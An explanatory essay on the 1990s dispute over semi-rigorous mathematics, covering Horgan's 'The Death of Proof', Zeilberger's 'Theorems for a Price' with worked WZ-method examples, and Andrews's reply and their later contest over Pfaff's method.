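# Zeilberger's "Theorems for a Price" and Andrews's reply: the 1990s dispute over semi-rigorous mathematics

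## Proof and computers in October 1993, and Horgan's "The Death of Proof"

In October 1993, Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Temple University in Philadelphia, described a practice he expected his colleagues to adopt, which he called semi-rigorous mathematics. They would accept results that a computer had shown to be almost certainly true, and print beside each one a price, the estimated cost of a full proof. *Theorems for a Price* (Zeilberger 1993) also forecast that mathematicians would eventually stop keeping track of the prices. George Andrews of Pennsylvania State University, who relied on Zeilberger's methods in his own research, replied that nothing in those methods supported the forecast.

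The essay appeared in the October 1993 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, which goes to all the society's members. According to Zeilberger's own record, the *Mathematical Intelligencer* reprinted it in Fall 1994, with Andrews's reply in the same issue. Andrews called the reply "The Death of Proof? Semi-Rigorous Mathematics? You've Got to Be Kidding". The phrase "death of proof" came from the cover story of the October 1993 *Scientific American*, by staff writer John Horgan, not from Zeilberger.

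### Why mathematicians ask for proof

A rigorous proof establishes a statement with certainty from accepted assumptions, by steps that others can check. No number of measurements could establish that the Pythagorean theorem holds for every right triangle. A pattern can hold in billions of cases, which makes it tempting to believe, and still fail in others. Horgan (1993) describes one such pattern in *The Death of Proof*.

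In the nineteenth century Franz Mertens made a conjecture based on a way of scoring whole numbers. A number scores +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if some prime divides it more than once. (The number 1 scores +1.) Mertens conjectured that the sum of the scores from 1 to n is never further from zero than the square root of n. By the early 1980s computers had confirmed this for at least the first 10 billion integers. In 1984 more extensive computations showed that the conjecture eventually fails, at numbers that may be as high as 10^(10^70).

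A number of that size has about 10^70 digits, so nobody found the failure by checking more cases one by one. The refutation was a proof that included a large calculation. Mertens's conjecture, if true, would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers (Horgan puts the link more weakly, as strong evidence). Anyone who had accepted the conjecture because it held in 10 billion cases would therefore have had to accept the Riemann hypothesis on the basis of a false conjecture.

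Computers can also carry out steps of a proof that are too long for people to do by hand. The standard example of a computer-assisted proof is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976. They argued that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one fragment from a finite list. They then used a computer to check, for each fragment, that any map containing it could be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps could, which meant that no map needs five. Horgan reports some 2,000 maps and 1,000 hours of computing, while Devlin (2017), in *How mathematicians learned to stop worrying and love the computer*, counts 1,476 configurations, and Krantz (2007), in *The Proof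 is in the Pudding*, gives 1,200 hours.

Unlike the evidence for the Mertens conjecture, the computer check covered every case on the list, so the theorem is certain if the program ran correctly. Mathematicians were troubled that no person could read the whole argument. Pierre Deligne, a Fields medalist, told Horgan that he believes a proof only if he understands it, and that a computer's mistakes are much harder to find than a person's.

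### Horgan's case

Horgan argued that the growing length of proofs and the spread of computers were undermining certainty in mathematics. Mathematicians might have to concede, as he thought many scientists already had, that their assertions are only "provisionally true, true until proved false". He expected proofs to lose their place as the supreme standard, though he said in the article that he was not claiming anyone wanted to abolish them.

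Horgan had strong examples of long proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, ran to some 500 articles and nearly 15,000 pages by more than 100 people. Its coordinator, Daniel Gorenstein, reputedly the only person who understood all of it, had died in 1992. In 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang had announced a 100-page proof about the densest packing of spheres, and experts still disagreed about whether it was sound.

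In June 1993 Andrew Wiles of Princeton announced a 200-page proof of Fermat's last theorem, the 350-year-old claim that x^N + y^N = z^N has no solutions in positive whole numbers when N is greater than 2. One observer estimated that a tenth of one percent of mathematicians were competent to judge the proof, and Horgan reported that the rest accepted it largely on reputation. Horgan also asked whether the proof was the last gasp of a dying culture, and he titled a sidebar on Wiles "A Splendid Anachronism?". Wiles had worked almost alone for seven years without using a computer, though he acknowledged that computer tests in the 1970s had encouraged the research he built on.

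Krantz recounts that two colleagues checking Wiles's manuscript, Katz and Illusie, found that he had asserted without proof that a certain group was finite, and that he could not at first supply the missing argument. Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor repaired the proof, which was published in 1995. So Horgan was right that the early applause rested on trust. But specialists found the error by reading the proof line by line, and nobody regarded the theorem as settled until the gap was closed.

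Much of Horgan's material on computers concerns experimental mathematics, in which researchers explore ideas through calculation and pictures. He visited the Geometry Center in Minneapolis, which received $2 million a year in public and university money. The center had produced *Not Knot*, a computer-animated "video proof" that dramatizes a theorem by William Thurston about the space around a knot. Horgan also described the new journal *Experimental Mathematics*, which a colleague of its editor wanted to rename the "Journal of Unproved Theorems". Thurston, another Fields medallist, told Horgan that mathematicians prove theorems "in a social context" and that very formal proofs are more likely to contain flaws than intuitive ones.

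Few of these people thought pictures could replace proofs. David Hoffman of the University of Massachusetts had used computer images to discover a new kind of minimal surface (a surface that, like a soap film, has the least area its boundary allows), and had then proved that it exists. He called proofs "the only laboratory instrument mathematicians have". Jean Taylor of Rutgers, whom Horgan presents as the model of the new style, denied that proofs were irrelevant. Thurston was discussing how mathematicians come to believe a proof, not whether they need one.

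Support for a real decline of proof came mainly from three others. Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, complained of an "obsession with proof". Ronald Graham of Bell Laboratories suspected that provable truths are tiny islands in a sea of results beyond unaided human thought. Keith Devlin predicted that the importance of proof would diminish within 50 years. He was then editing the "Computers and Mathematics" section of the *Notices*, the journal that printed Zeilberger's essay. Proof had not given way by December 1994, when Devlin closed the section because, as he recalls in *An Unlikely Marriage of Mathematicians and Computers*, the computer had become an ordinary research tool.

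Horgan gave the doubters a fair amount of space. Steven Krantz complained that pictures of fractals attracted money more easily than algebraic geometry did. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had warned in July 1993 that relaxing rigour had sometimes ended disastrously, and that computer experiments could not replace proofs. David Stoutemyer had collected 18 algebra problems that standard mathematical software got wrong.

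The article also describes QED, a project led by Robert Boyer of the University of Texas to put all of modern mathematics into a single database in which programs would check every proof. QED's supporters wanted more computing to get more certainty, which runs counter to the article's title. In *Rigor in contemporary mathematics*, Boyer (1993) responded to an earlier piece by Horgan on Jaffe and Quinn's warning, and said he would not have expected any contemporary mathematician to doubt the distinction between conjecture and proof.

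### Proofs checked by sampling

The newest idea in the article, and the closest to Zeilberger's theme, was the "transparent" proof. László Babai of the University of Chicago had developed it two years earlier with Lance Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Mario Szegedy and Leonid Levin. A reader checks such a proof at a few randomly chosen places and gets a probability that it is correct.

A mathematician first has to write the whole proof in formal logic. A program then translates the logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes the product ab, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. Whether each step follows from earlier ones becomes a question about polynomials. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, at most 10 if neither has degree above 10. A mistake that would affect one line of an ordinary proof therefore spoils a large part of the encoded version. Error-correcting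 codes similarly spread out a message so that noise can't alter it undetected. The checker picks some entries in the encoded proof at random and tests whether they are consistent.

If one round of such tests catches a faulty proof at least half the time, twenty independent rounds will all miss it with a probability of at most 1 in 2^20, which is less than one in a million. About 270 rounds bring the probability below 1 in 10^80, roughly one divided by the number of particles in the universe, which is the level of doubt Levin mentioned to Horgan. The drawback is that, by Horgan's figures, a proof of 1,000 lines could grow to a billion lines.

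Babai conceded that transparent proofs give up "the absolute certainty of a Euclidean proof", and Horgan took this as one more sign of decline. It is weak evidence of decline, because the checker chooses the entries at random, which makes the bound on the error itself a theorem. Nobody could have put such a bound on Mertens's 10 billion cases. Somebody must also have the complete proof before anyone can encode it. Zeilberger called his own scheme only "vaguely reminiscent" of transparent proofs, and it differed greatly from them because it dealt with statements whose full proof nobody had paid to find.

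### The link to Zeilberger and Andrews

The text of Horgan's article names neither Zeilberger nor Andrews. Zeilberger dated his essay July 1993 and revised it in August, before the October *Scientific American* was out, so he was not responding to Horgan. Both pieces appeared in October 1993, and they share a theme and some background, including transparent proofs and the warning from Jaffe and Quinn.

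In his half of Zeilberger and Andrews (1994), *Theorems for a price*, Andrews borrows Horgan's title and calls the end of Horgan's article disturbing. The article ends with a January 1993 seminar for high school teachers at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley, titled "Are Proofs in High School Geometry Obsolete?". The mathematicians there insisted that proofs were crucial, and the teachers replied that most of their students no longer saw the point of them. Horgan was reporting a disagreement, but he gave the teachers the last word. Andrews feared that talk of the end of rigour would help people who already wanted less proof in schools.

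### The reaction

In an early newsgroup post, which Slind (1993) passed on in *sci. am. article on experimental math*, Richard Gaylord recommended Horgan's article and thought its title appropriate. But most of the mathematicians who wrote to the magazine were angry. Hoffman accused Horgan of sensationalism. Thurston, in a letter the magazine published, said that this was "a golden age for mathematics and for proof" and that "The Life of Proof" would have been a better title.

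Horgan gave his side in 2012, after Thurston's death, in Scientific American's *How William Thurston (RIP) Helped Bring About "The Death of Proof"*. He wrote that Thurston had read a draft, made minor corrections and liked its general thrust. After publication, by Horgan's account, Thurston explained that he had to distance himself from the article because it could harm his efforts to reform mathematics. This version of events rests on Horgan's recollection alone.

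Hoffman and his colleague Hermann Karcher found a better retort. Computer experiments had suggested a new minimal surface, made by adding a handle to one that Celso Costa had discovered. Hoffman and Karcher named it the Horgan surface because it does not exist. For the surface to close up, certain quantities called periods must equal exactly zero. Zeleny (2015), in *Horgan Minimal Non-Surface*, explains that they all seem to vanish on the computer, but one of them only becomes extremely small, which leaves a gap, and in the limit the shape degenerates. Hoffman and Karcher had not proved that the surface was impossible. Weber (1998) proved it in *On the Horgan minimal non-surface*. Horgan (2024), in *The "Horgan Surface" and "The Death of Proof"*, enjoys the irony that their retort lacked a proof and regrets nothing, though the episode shows, like the Mertens conjecture he had described himself,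 that numerical evidence can mislead.

In 2019 Horgan asked several people how his thesis had held up and published their replies as *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All*. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit was struck by how little had changed, and saw no sign that software was any closer than in 1993 to competing with the best human experts. The computer-checked AI proofs of 2026 have made his answer out of date. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also posted his reply as *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, listed major theorems proved since 1993. He argued that rigour persists because a researcher who works without proofs may know when to trust the results, but other people usually do not. And if even one group in a field insists on rigour, he added, the earlier work it builds on has to be rigorous as well.

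A reader then asked Aaronson why mathematicians do not settle more questions by random sampling. He could not think of an interesting theorem that depended on it, but other readers could. Daniel Gottesman cited work on quantum error correction by Panos Aliferis and Andrew Cross, who had too many combinations of faults to count and so estimated the number from a random sample. Another reader pointed to a paper in probability theory by Balister, Bollobás and Walters. It rigorously reduces its problem to showing that a high-dimensional integral is large enough, then relies on a random simulation for that step. A known method would settle the integral with certainty, but it requires a great deal of computation in high dimensions. The paper's result is close to the kind of theorem Zeilberger had described in 1993.

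## Zeilberger's case: near-certainty at a fraction of the cost

Zeilberger based his forecast on identities, statements that two expressions are equal for all permitted values of their variables. By 1993 he and Herbert Wilf had a set of algorithms, called the WZ method, that could prove a large class of identities about sums by computer. They worked on every known natural example, but it was easy to invent artificial ones that needed too much time and memory. Zeilberger was sure that natural examples this demanding would turn up too. For those, a small part of the computation would show that the identity was almost certainly true, and he saw little reason to pay for the rest.

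Zeilberger leads up to his argument with a list of ten identities, roughly in order of sophistication. The first is 2 + 2 = 4, which he says was very deep when cave-dwellers discovered it, because it covers bears and apples alike. The next four are the expansion of (a + b)^3, the formula for sin(x + y), an identity for Fibonacci numbers, and the binomial theorem. Numbers six to eight are harder sums, two of which lead to famous theorems of Rogers and Ramanujan and of Jacobi. Proving these sums once took ingenuity, but computers could do it routinely by 1993, so Zeilberger calls all eight identities trivial. The ninth is the Atiyah–Singer index theorem, a deep result connecting analysis and topology. The tenth is the Riemann hypothesis, written as an equation: Re(s) = ½ for every non-real zero s of the zeta function. (It was open in 1993. AI produced a proof in November 2026, which Quanta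 Magazine's *Transformation* covered at the time.) He thought people would quite likely consider the last two trivial in two hundred years.

The list shows that what counts as deep depends on the tools available, but there is a large jump after the eighth item. Algorithms existed for the first eight, and stating the Riemann hypothesis as an equation does not provide an algorithm for it.

### How the WZ method proves an identity

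C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A simple identity is that C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,n) = 2^n. For n = 3, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8. A computer that checked the identity for one n after another would never finish.

The WZ method starts by dividing by the right-hand side, a trick that Zeilberger credits to Wilf. With F(n,k) = C(n,k)/2^n, the claim becomes that the sum of F(n,k) over all k is 1 for every n. This is plainly true for n = 0, so it is enough to show that the sum stays the same whenever n goes up by one. To do that, the computer looks for a second function G with

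F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k).

Adding up the left side over all k gives the change in the sum. The right side telescopes, meaning that each value of G appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except the values at the two far ends, which are zero. The change is therefore zero, and the identity holds for every n.

What makes the method so compact is that G is always F multiplied by a rational function R(n,k), meaning one polynomial divided by another. Anyone who has R can reconstruct G and check the equation, so R by itself is a proof certificate. For this example

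R(n,k) = −k / (2(n+1−k)),

which gives G(n,k) = −C(n,k−1)/2^(n+1). At n = 2 the cancellation works like this, with G(2,4) = 0 at the far end:

| k | F(2,k) | F(3,k) | F(3,k) − F(2,k) | G(2,k) | G(2,k+1) − G(2,k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 | −1/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 |

Checking every n at once takes only routine algebra. Dividing the equation by F(n,k) cancels the factorials, and both sides simplify to (2k − n − 1)/(2(n+1−k)).

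Zeilberger (1998), in *WZ Theory, Chapter II*, used the same identity to demonstrate a one-line proof by his computer, which he calls Shalosh B. Ekhad. The printed certificate, k/2(n−k−1), is a misprint. At n = 5 and k = 2, the left side of the divided equation is −1/4, but the misprinted certificate makes the right side 1. This one mismatch is enough to show the error, whereas a match would have been weaker evidence, since a wrong certificate can agree at one pair of values by chance.

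The two-term equation does not always have a solution. Tesler (1999), in *WZ method demo*, works through a sum that equals 1 for every n but has no certificate of this form. The computer instead finds a relation between three successive sums, from which the identity follows with some extra work. The general theorem behind the method guarantees a relation of some length for every sum in a broad class. Zeilberger's essay assumes the two-term form, which he says is enough in the vast majority of cases.

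### The cheap test

Checking a certificate is easy, and most of the computation goes into finding it. The algorithm can work out the denominator of R in advance and bound the degree of its numerator. In the example, this leaves R = (a + bk)/(2(n+1−k)), where a and b are unknown and may depend on n. Substituting this into the equation and clearing denominators gives a polynomial in k on each side. The coefficients of k² and k and the constant terms must match, which gives three equations for a and b.

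Zeilberger's shortcut is to put a number in place of n before solving. With n = 5 the equations are

−2b = 2,  4b − 2a = −4,  5a + 6b = −6.

The first gives b = −1, and the second then gives a = 0. The third agrees with these values, which was not guaranteed.

Now take the false identity with 3^n in place of 2^n, and 3 in place of 2 in the denominator of R. The equations become

−2b = 3,  4b − 2a = −9,  5a + 6b = −12.

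The first two equations force b = −3/2 and a = 3/2, which makes the left side of the third −3/2 instead of −12. There is no solution, so the false identity fails.

Solving for general n is just as easy in an example this small, but it can be hopeless in a large one. A computer solves linear equations by repeatedly multiplying rows and subtracting one from another. If the entries are polynomials in n, they tend to get longer with each step. Even if the computer removes common factors at every stage, entries that start at degree 10 can reach about degree 1,000 after a hundred steps, and a system with a hundred unknowns has around 10,000 entries. If n is fixed, every entry is a number, and the computer can keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime so that the numbers never grow.

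Kauers, Koutschan and Zeilberger (2008) faced this problem in *A Proof of George Andrews' and Dave Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture*. The conjecture gives a formula for counting a symmetric class of three-dimensional box stackings. Their approach led to a system with 440 unknowns whose entries were ratios of polynomials in a variable q. They judged that solving it directly would make the entries grow astronomically large. They solved it quickly when they set q to 2 and took remainders modulo the prime 2^31 − 1.

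### How unlikely is a false pass?

Zeilberger argues that the test can be trusted because a random system with more equations than unknowns is "unlikely" to have a solution. This is only a rule of thumb, since the systems come from highly structured formulas and are not random, and he does not quantify "unlikely". Strictly, passing at n = 5 proves only that the sums for n = 5 and n = 6 are equal.

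Kauers and colleagues relied on a similar judgement and on other evidence. None of the integers in their solution was larger than 43, whereas a chance solution would probably have contained some near a billion. The solution also correctly predicted values that they had not used to find it. This is good scientific evidence, but it has no proved error rate.

There is a stronger argument that the essay does not make. If we leave n general in the two small examples, the three equations in each have a solution exactly when a certain determinant, a quantity calculated from their coefficients, is zero. The determinant is a polynomial in n of degree at most 2. For the true identity it is zero for every n. For the false one it is (n+1)(n+2), which is zero only at n = −1 and n = −2. A polynomial of degree at most 2 has at most two roots unless it is zero everywhere, so an identity that passes three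 quick tests, each at a different value of n, is proved for all n.

In a large problem the degree might be 10,000, and testing 10,001 values could take too long, so it helps to choose values at random. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere is zero at a random point with probability at most d/N, if each variable has N equally likely values. With a degree of 10,000 and a trillion values to choose from, a system with no general solution has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of passing a single test.

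So someone willing to work out the degree could often replace Zeilberger's "unlikely" with a theorem. Semi-rigorous identities would then rest on much better evidence than the Mertens conjecture did, because nobody knew how many cases that conjecture could pass and still be false. Zeilberger's test also gives evidence that a certificate exists before anyone has found it, whereas the checker for Babai's transparent proofs can only sample a complete proof that somebody has already written.

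### Theorems with price tags

Zeilberger speculated that the same would happen in other parts of mathematics. Mathematicians would know how to find a proof or refutation of many results but be unable or unwilling to pay for it. He called absolute certainty a waste of money, unless the identity was known to imply the Riemann hypothesis.

Zeilberger imagined the abstract of a paper from about 2100, which states that the Goldbach conjecture is true, "in a certain precise sense", with probability larger than 0.99999, and that it could be settled completely for $10 billion. Other mathematicians could rely on such a result if they stated its price. If statement A costs p and statement B costs q, then a statement C deduced from both costs p + q. Mathematicians might sometimes pay to prove a whole chain of boring identities completely because it led to an interesting one, but they would leave most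 identities without a complete proof.

The addition rule gives an upper limit on the cost of C. If A and B both depend on the same unproved identity, that identity has to be paid for only once, so C costs less than p + q.

The Goldbach conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a poor example because nobody knows a finite calculation that would settle it. To quote a price, someone needs a procedure that is certain to finish, which WZ theory provides for its identities. A search for a counterexample to Goldbach will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise the search will go on forever. Computers have confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18.

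Goldbach's conjecture is still open and still has no price, though AI has come nearer to it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved in September 2026 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, and the proof assistant Lean confirmed the proof. A prime has exactly one prime factor, so this result would follow from Goldbach's conjecture, but the conjecture does not follow from it.

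Zeilberger was describing mathematics in 2100 and assumed that a suitable theory would exist by then. But all his evidence came from identities, and even there he had no real example of a proof too expensive to finish. Kauers, Zeilberger and their colleagues acknowledge that Zeilberger had no natural examples in 1993.

### What a probability of 0.99999 could mean

The Goldbach conjecture is either true or false, so it is not obvious what it would mean to give it a probability. In a randomised test of an identity, the probability has a clear meaning because it comes from the test's random choices. A false identity would pass with a probability of at most, say, 1 in 100,000.

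Even this differs from the probability that an identity is true once it has passed, which also depends on how many false identities people test. Suppose somebody tests a million conjectured identities, of which only 1,000 are true. All 1,000 pass, along with about 10 of the 999,000 false ones. Roughly 1% of the identities that passed are then false, which is about a thousand times the test's error rate.

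In *Why Semi-Rigorous Proofs are at least as good as so-called Rigorous Proofs*, Zeilberger (2009) described semi-rigorous proofs as ones that sufficient computing could make fully rigorous "with probability %100". This is the probability of completing the proof, but the description leaves open where the number comes from.

Goldbach has no randomised test, so the figure in the imagined abstract would have to express a degree of belief. The best defence of such figures is based on betting. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, treats a person's probability for an unproved statement as the odds at which they would accept a fair bet. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.99999 would risk $99,999 to win $1. MacFie's example is the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, which is fixed, but a person who knows only that it is odd can reasonably give each of the five odd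 digits a chance of one in five. It is coherent to assign a probability to a statement that is already settled in principle, because the uncertainty comes from the limits of what people can compute.

It is harder to say whether any particular probability is right, because the perfect answer for a single statement is always 0 or 1. MacFie therefore scores the method that produces the probabilities over a whole class of problems, as one would judge a weather forecaster over many days. This could work well for identities, since a computer can generate thousands of them and prove enough to show how often the quick test is wrong.

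The probability assigned to Goldbach's conjecture would depend on the class of conjectures someone chose to put it in. A class of old conjectures that had passed billions of checks would include some that were later proved and at least one, the Mertens conjecture, that was later disproved. Kurt Gödel once suggested that a certain statement about the digits of pi becomes more probable, approaching certainty, as more digits are checked. The logician George Boolos wondered how many digits it would take to get past 0.999, and there is no agreed way to tell. A bet on such a statement might also never be settled, because the statement might have neither a proof nor a refutation. MacFie accepts that some subjectivity would remain. Two competent mathematicians could print different probabilities for Goldbach from the same evidence.

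### Combining results

Zeilberger gave a rule for adding prices but none for combining probabilities. Suppose a theorem depends on 1,000 results, each with a probability of error of at most 0.00001. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01, so the probability that all are correct is only guaranteed to be at least 0.99. With 100,000 results, there is no guarantee. MacFie raises this as a practical objection to publishing probabilities, because mathematicians are used to combining as many proved statements as they like without losing certainty.

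This is easy to fix for identities with a proved error bound. Running the test twice with independent random choices lowers the bound from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, so the chance of any error among 100,000 results is at most 1 in 100,000. No similar fix is available for Goldbach's conjecture, because checking another trillion even numbers does not reduce the doubt by any known amount.

A price cannot replace the missing probability either. Some statements with weak evidence would be cheap to settle, and others with overwhelming evidence would be very expensive. A reader who sees p + q, the cost of removing the doubt, beside a theorem therefore can't tell from it how much doubt there is.

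In the last stage of Zeilberger's forecast, mathematicians stop putting prices on theorems. He expected that as full proofs became more expensive, mathematicians would accept that they could know few non-trivial results with old-fashioned certainty. Mathematics would then be non-rigorous, and future colleagues might regard those who still insisted on rigour as harmless eccentrics. *The Method(!) of "Guess and Check"* (2015) repeats the forecast with a nearer date, predicting that within fifty years at most, mathematicians in every field would be able to abandon fully rigorous proofs safely. It counts Fermat's last theorem among the "relatively trivial" statements for which such proofs are possible.

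This last stage conflicts with the essay's own condition that people may rely on a priced theorem provided its price is stated. Without a stated price, a reader could not tell an identity that had passed a well-understood test from a guess that had only gone unrefuted for a long time. If an important theorem later turned out to depend on a long chain of unproved results, nobody would know which ones to pay to have proved.

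## Andrews's reply, and how the exchange ended

Andrews did not dispute Zeilberger's mathematics. In 1993 he had published, with Zeilberger and Zeilberger's computer, a computer-generated proof of the eighth identity on Zeilberger's list, which leads to Jacobi's theorem on sums of four squares. In his reply Andrews called some of Zeilberger's theorems breathtaking, including one, proved with David Bressoud, that Andrews himself had conjectured. He called the WZ method "a godsend" to his own research. But he saw "not one scintilla of evidence" in any of this that mathematics was about to become non-rigorous.

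The reply is easy to miss because databases list the two opposed articles as one joint paper. The catalogue of Andrews's university names Zeilberger and Andrews as co-authors, uses Zeilberger's title, *Theorems for a Price*, and has as its abstract Andrews's conclusion, which attacks Zeilberger's article.

### What Andrews would have accepted as evidence

Andrews asked for identities that Zeilberger's computer had discovered, that mattered to mathematics outside the search for identities, and that were too complicated for Zeilberger's algorithm to prove. Andrews wrote that until Zeilberger could provide some, he had "exactly no evidence that his Brave New World is on its way".

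The demand for an identity too complicated to prove challenges the essay's central argument. If the algorithm can always finish a proof, nobody has to settle for near-certainty, and Zeilberger himself had said that it worked on every natural identity then known.

Andrews wanted an example with outside importance, which rules out problems that someone has made difficult on purpose. *Curing The Andrews Syndrome* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 1996) gives the example of adding up the 100,000th powers of C(n,0), C(n,1), …, C(n,n). Probably no computer of the time could have found the relation between successive sums, but nobody needed it. But people are also more willing to pay for a proof when the result is important. Zeilberger himself would have paid for certainty about an identity that implied the Riemann hypothesis. So Andrews's example had to be important enough for people to use but too expensive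 for them to prove.

It is less clear why the computer should have to discover the identity. The cost of a proof doesn't depend on who found the statement, so an identity found by a physicist would have served just as well if its proof were too expensive. But the demand is relevant to another part of Zeilberger's forecast. He expected computers to do for mathematics what the telescope did for astronomy, and to turn up so many new facts that some mathematicians would stop caring about absolute certainty.

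Andrews had an example of computer discovery in his reply, which Zeilberger (1996), in *Opinion 10*, describes and disputes. Gregory's series says that π = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). After 500,000 terms the sum is wrong in the sixth decimal place, yet most of the digits after that are right:

| | Digits |
|---|---|
| π | 3.141592 653589 793238 462643 383279 |
| Sum of 500,000 terms | 3.141590 653589 793240 462643 383269 |

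A computer had turned up this pattern, but it took three mathematicians, Jonathan Borwein, Peter Borwein and Karl Dilcher, to prove and explain it. If n is twice the number of terms, so that n is a million here, the sum falls short of π by 2/n − 2/n³ + 10/n⁵ − …, and each of these corrections changes only a digit or two. Zeilberger answered that Gert Almkvist had sent him one line of code for the algebra program Maple that does essentially the same work in under a second. That is a good answer to the claim that explanations need people, although a person still had to know which expansion to ask for. But it doesn't support Zeilberger's forecast, because the exact answer took almost no computing in this case.

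It was reasonable to ask Zeilberger for an example in 1994, because he had written that the signs of change were already visible and that identities too expensive to prove would "undoubtedly" appear. He had placed these identities "in the future", so not having one yet did not make his forecast false, and Andrews said only that it had no evidence behind it. The main weakness of Andrews's test is that it covers only Zeilberger's algorithm. An identity might be beyond the algorithm's reach and still have an affordable proof by some other method, as Andrews himself soon showed.

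### Schools and prophecy

Andrews wrote that he regretted having to publish the reply, and that articles announcing the death of rigour had side effects. He said that many supporters of "educational reform" were already belittling proof and questioning whether there are right answers, and that Zeilberger had inadvertently given them "unfounded ammunition". He allowed that readers who knew of a campaign to put the Continuum Hypothesis, a famous question about infinite sets, into the school standards might think he was exaggerating. He asked them not to write to him, as he could take "only so many shocks".

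Andrews had long held this concern. In *Interview with George E. Andrews* (Mansour, 2021), he said he had opposed almost every reform of mathematics teaching since the New Math of the 1960s. He gave a talk titled "Calculus Reform: Disintegration By Parts".

The worry about schools does not show that Zeilberger was wrong, since a correct forecast can also have bad effects. It depends on the word "unfounded", which in turn depends on Andrews's argument about evidence. A reformer who doubted that there were right answers would also have had to misread the essay to find support in it, because Zeilberger's priced theorems do have right answers that someone could pay to find.

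Zeilberger had allowed two centuries for the Riemann hypothesis to become trivial, and Andrews was also suspicious of such "grand predictions of life in 2193". He recommended Max Dublin's book *Futurehype*, on modern prophets, and joked about a Precognition Society that had to postpone its meeting "due to unforeseen circumstances". His objection is a reason to give less weight to any long-range forecast, including one that proof will keep its place for another two hundred years.

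### Pfaff's method against the computer

By the time the reply appeared, the two men were already competing over an identity in which a certain sum, with two free parameters x and z, always equals zero. Andrews needed it to evaluate a determinant connected with counting box stackings. Zeilberger's program EKHAD had proved only a special case, with a fixed number in place of z, and Andrews showed that proof at a conference in Ann Arbor in June 1994. According to Ekhad and Zeilberger, it took up fourteen transparencies, which Andrews had taped together and rolled down onto the floor.

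Andrews proved the full identity by hand, using a method that he said no one had used since Johann Friedrich Pfaff in 1797. A textbook identity shows how his method differs from the WZ method. The identity is V(m,a,b) = C(m+a,b), where V(m,a,b) is the sum of C(m,k) × C(a,b−k) over all k.

Following Pfaff, we compare the sum for m with the sum for m − 1 and let the other parameters change:

V(m,a,b) = V(m−1,a,b) + V(m−1,a,b−1).

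C(m+a,b) obeys the same rule, and the two sides agree at m = 0, so they always agree. The WZ method keeps a and b fixed, and the relation it finds is

(m+1+a−b) V(m+1,a,b) = (m+1+a) V(m,a,b).

Both relations are easy here. In harder problems, shifting the parameters, as Pfaff's method allows, can keep the relations short, but the shifted sum may belong to a different identity that also needs a proof. Andrews had to prove twenty identities together to get the one he wanted. He found the identities by experiment, then had to choose, from many possible relations, twenty that would prove them all.

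In *Pfaff's Method (III)*, submitted in December 1994, Andrews compared his method with the computer's. He called Zeilberger's discoveries "powerful and important" and his philosophical conclusions "quite wrong-headed". With x = 1/2 and z = 1/7, the computer's certificate for the original identity contained a polynomial of 180 terms, many with coefficients of more than thirty digits. Zeilberger then borrowed the idea of shifting parameters and found a proof for all x and z, but its polynomial had 944 terms and filled twelve pages. The program still could not prove another of the twenty identities. Using Zeilberger's phrase, Andrews remarked that proving it that way might "not be worth the money". Even if the computer succeeded, he wrote, its proof would give little insight and nobody could check it by hand, whereas people could check every step of his own proof.

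Andrews readily acknowledged that he could not use his own approach, Pfaff's method, to prove Whipple's theorem, which equates two different sums. The theorem could be proved smoothly with the WZ method, and he said that Pfaff's method was in general "no match" for the WZ method. Herbert Wilf and Marko Petkovšek had meanwhile used WZ techniques to give a short proof of the special case that the determinant required. There was therefore a full computer-based proof, at a reasonable cost, of the part of the problem that mattered beyond the search for identities.

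Andrews printed Zeilberger's response in the same paper. Zeilberger proposed solving the equations for many particular values of the parameters, reconstructing the general solution from them, and sharing the work among several computers. He said the difficult identity was nowhere near the limit of what was feasible. This was a sensible defence of the algorithm, but it meant that the identity was not an example of a theorem whose proof was too expensive to finish.

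Andrews hoped the contest would count as a refutation of the 1993 essay, since people had directed the computers and "nowhere in all this did computers do it on their own". That was true, and it was evidence against Zeilberger's talk of machine mathematicians. But the essay's main claim was about the cost of certainty, and that claim does not depend on who directs the computer.

### Proofs at $300 each

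In August 1996 Ekhad and Zeilberger explained the fourteen transparencies. Zeilberger had made a typing mistake in a rarely used part of the program. After he corrected it, EKHAD quickly proved the full identity, and the proof fitted on less than one transparency.

Zeilberger assumed the corrected program would prove the rest of the twenty just as easily. Andrews asked whether it could, and it ran out of memory on eighteen of them when x and z were both left as variables. It took about an hour with a number in place of one of them, and only seconds with numbers in place of both.

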